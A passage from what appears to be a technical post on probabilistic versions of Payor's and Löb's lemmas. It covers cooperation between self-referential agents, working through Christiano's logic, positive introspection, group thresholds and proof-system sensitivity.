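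If Alice instead uses A ↔ □(□A→B), she can't be certain that she will defect. If she were, she would be certain that □A is false, so she would also be certain of □A→B and would cooperate. If Bob cooperates whenever he believes that she will, □A→B is his rule, so it has probability 1. By the reflection principle, she is certain that its probability is above the threshold, so A has probability 1, and then so does B. This argument needs neither weak distribution nor the disputed step between probability and proof.

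With A→B, the proof needs the logic itself to *prove* positive introspection, □P→□□P. This is stronger than Kumar's reflection principle, which describes the agent from outside and says that if its probability for P is in fact above t, then it is certain of □P. Kumar doesn't address whether the logic proves □P→□□P, and no other published source seems to settle it, but we can settle it with a self-referring sentence.

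Let the threshold be 0.9, and let S be equivalent to ¬□S, so S is true if and only if its probability is at most 0.9.

1. If S had probability above 0.9, the agent would be certain of □S, and S would have probability 0. If S had probability below 0.9, the agent would be certain of ¬□S, and S would have probability 1. So S has probability exactly 0.9.
2. S is equivalent to ¬□S, so □S has probability 0.1.
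3. Since 0.1 is below the threshold, the agent is certain that it doesn't believe □S. So □□S has probability 0.
4. □S→□□S is false when □S is true and □□S is false, which has probability 0.1. So □S→□□S has probability 0.9.

Every theorem has probability 1 in this logic, so □S→□□S isn't a theorem. The same argument works for any threshold above 1/2. Christiano's logic therefore lacks the form of positive introspection that the proof for A→B requires.

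This makes a difference to the game. Let Alice's rule be A ↔ □(A→B), and let Bob's be B ↔ □A. The reflection principle allows the following probabilities:

| Sentence | Probability |
|---|---|
| **A** | 0.1 |
| **B** | 0 |
| **A→B** | 0.9 |

Bob defects because the probability of A is well below the threshold. Since B is certainly false, A→B is true only when A is false, which has probability 0.9. That is exactly the threshold, so the agents can assign probability 0.1 to its being slightly above. Alice cooperates exactly when it is above, so A has probability 0.1 and the numbers are consistent. The principle also allows both to cooperate with certainty, but Alice's rule doesn't guarantee this, whereas with □A→B cooperation was the only possibility.

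We can sort the other constructions in the same way, by listing what each Löb-free proof uses besides necessitation (with FairBot's proof by Löb's theorem for comparison):

| Construction | Further principles used |
|---|---|
| **Two FairBots** | distribution, positive introspection, self-reference |
| **A→B, with a Bob who responds to □A** | weak distribution, positive introspection |
| **□A→B, with the same Bob** | none |
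| **□A→B, used by both agents** | weak distribution |
| **Alice's own trigger, with a Bob who responds to □A** | weak distribution, positive introspection |
| **Separate checks by three agents** | distribution, positive introspection |
| **One trigger for the whole group** | none |
| **Critch's group check** | weak distribution |

Payor now prefers a trigger that supposes its own activation (X) to one that supposes its *provable* activation (□X). For uncertain agents, both triggers need positive introspection if Bob responds to Alice rather than to the trigger. If he responds directly to □X, the trigger that supposes □X needs only necessitation, but the one that supposes X still needs positive introspection.

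Christiano's logic gives probability 1 to everything its theory proves, so its agents are uncertain only about what the theory leaves undecided. Kumar notes that no computer can calculate the logic's probabilities. A real program is also uncertain about mathematics that it hasn't had time to work out, and the results above don't cover that uncertainty.

### Groups with different thresholds

Kumar extends the lemma to groups whose members require different levels of confidence. Suppose Alice's threshold is 0.6, Bob's is 0.8 and Carol's is 0.95. Let E be "everyone cooperates", and let □P now mean that P has probability above 0.95, the highest of the three. Each agent cooperates if □E→E has a probability above its own threshold. If that probability is above 0.95, it exceeds all three thresholds, so everyone cooperates. This gives □(□E→E)→E, and E follows by the probabilistic lemma.

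Kumar requires the evidence that the group cooperates to exceed "each and every member's individual threshold for cooperation". He begins by giving each agent its own probabilities, but his proof works only if the agents share them, because otherwise we can't infer Alice's confidence from Carol's. We can avoid the need for shared probabilities by reading □P as "each member's probability for P is above that member's threshold", much as Critch's group check combined three proof systems. This □ obeys weak distribution if each member's beliefs do, and no one has to find the highest threshold.

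A commenter asked what happens if the agents are unreliable, so that meeting the threshold only makes each of them *likely* to cooperate. If each of the three then cooperates with probability above 0.9, all three cooperate with probability above 0.7, because their chances of failing to cooperate add up to less than 0.3. If each probability were only slightly above 2/3, the guaranteed probability that all three cooperate would be barely above zero.

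The commenter's version of the proof ends with a belief that everyone cooperates (E), while Kumar's ends with E itself. Demski thought this difference was important because the belief is more loosely connected to the agents actually cooperating. When PA proves that the agents cooperate, we conclude that they do, because we trust PA. When the conclusion is only that E has probability above 0.7, we should expect cooperation if the agents' probability estimates are reasonably accurate.

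In a note dated 24 October 2024 at the top of *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, Kumar calls the post's framing "somewhat confused" and asks readers not to take it literally, though he stands by some of the core intuitions. The lemma follows easily from the two rules, so the doubt is about whether this logic has those rules and whether its agents model anything well.

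### Confidence in two proof systems

A probabilistic version might also answer Demski's complaint in *Comparing Payor & Löb* that cooperation by Löb's theorem can depend on which of two systems an agent reasons in, even if the agent is confident that both are sound.

Suppose again that Alice cooperates if and only if PA is consistent. A Bob who needs a proof of A then cooperates in PA+1 but not in PA, even though almost nobody who trusts PA doubts its consistency. Now suppose Bob instead cooperates if his probability for A is above 0.95. If he starts from PA and gives its consistency a probability of 0.99, A also has probability 0.99, and if he starts from PA+1, A has probability 1, so he cooperates in both cases. The change of system would affect his action only if his threshold were between 0.99 and 1.

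This example works because Alice's action doesn't depend on Bob's beliefs. When each agent's action depends on what the other believes, as with the two uncertain FairBots, replacing proofs with probabilities can remove the guarantee of cooperation. Demski hoped a decision procedure based on Payor's lemma would keep the guarantee without the sensitivity to proof systems, but he hasn't derived one for probabilities.

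The newer possible-worlds arguments, beginning with *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* in March 2026, don't apply directly to this problem. Their models always satisfy full distribution, because if P→Q and P both hold at every world accessible from a given world, then Q does too. Beliefs above a threshold don't always satisfy it, so they need a different kind of model.
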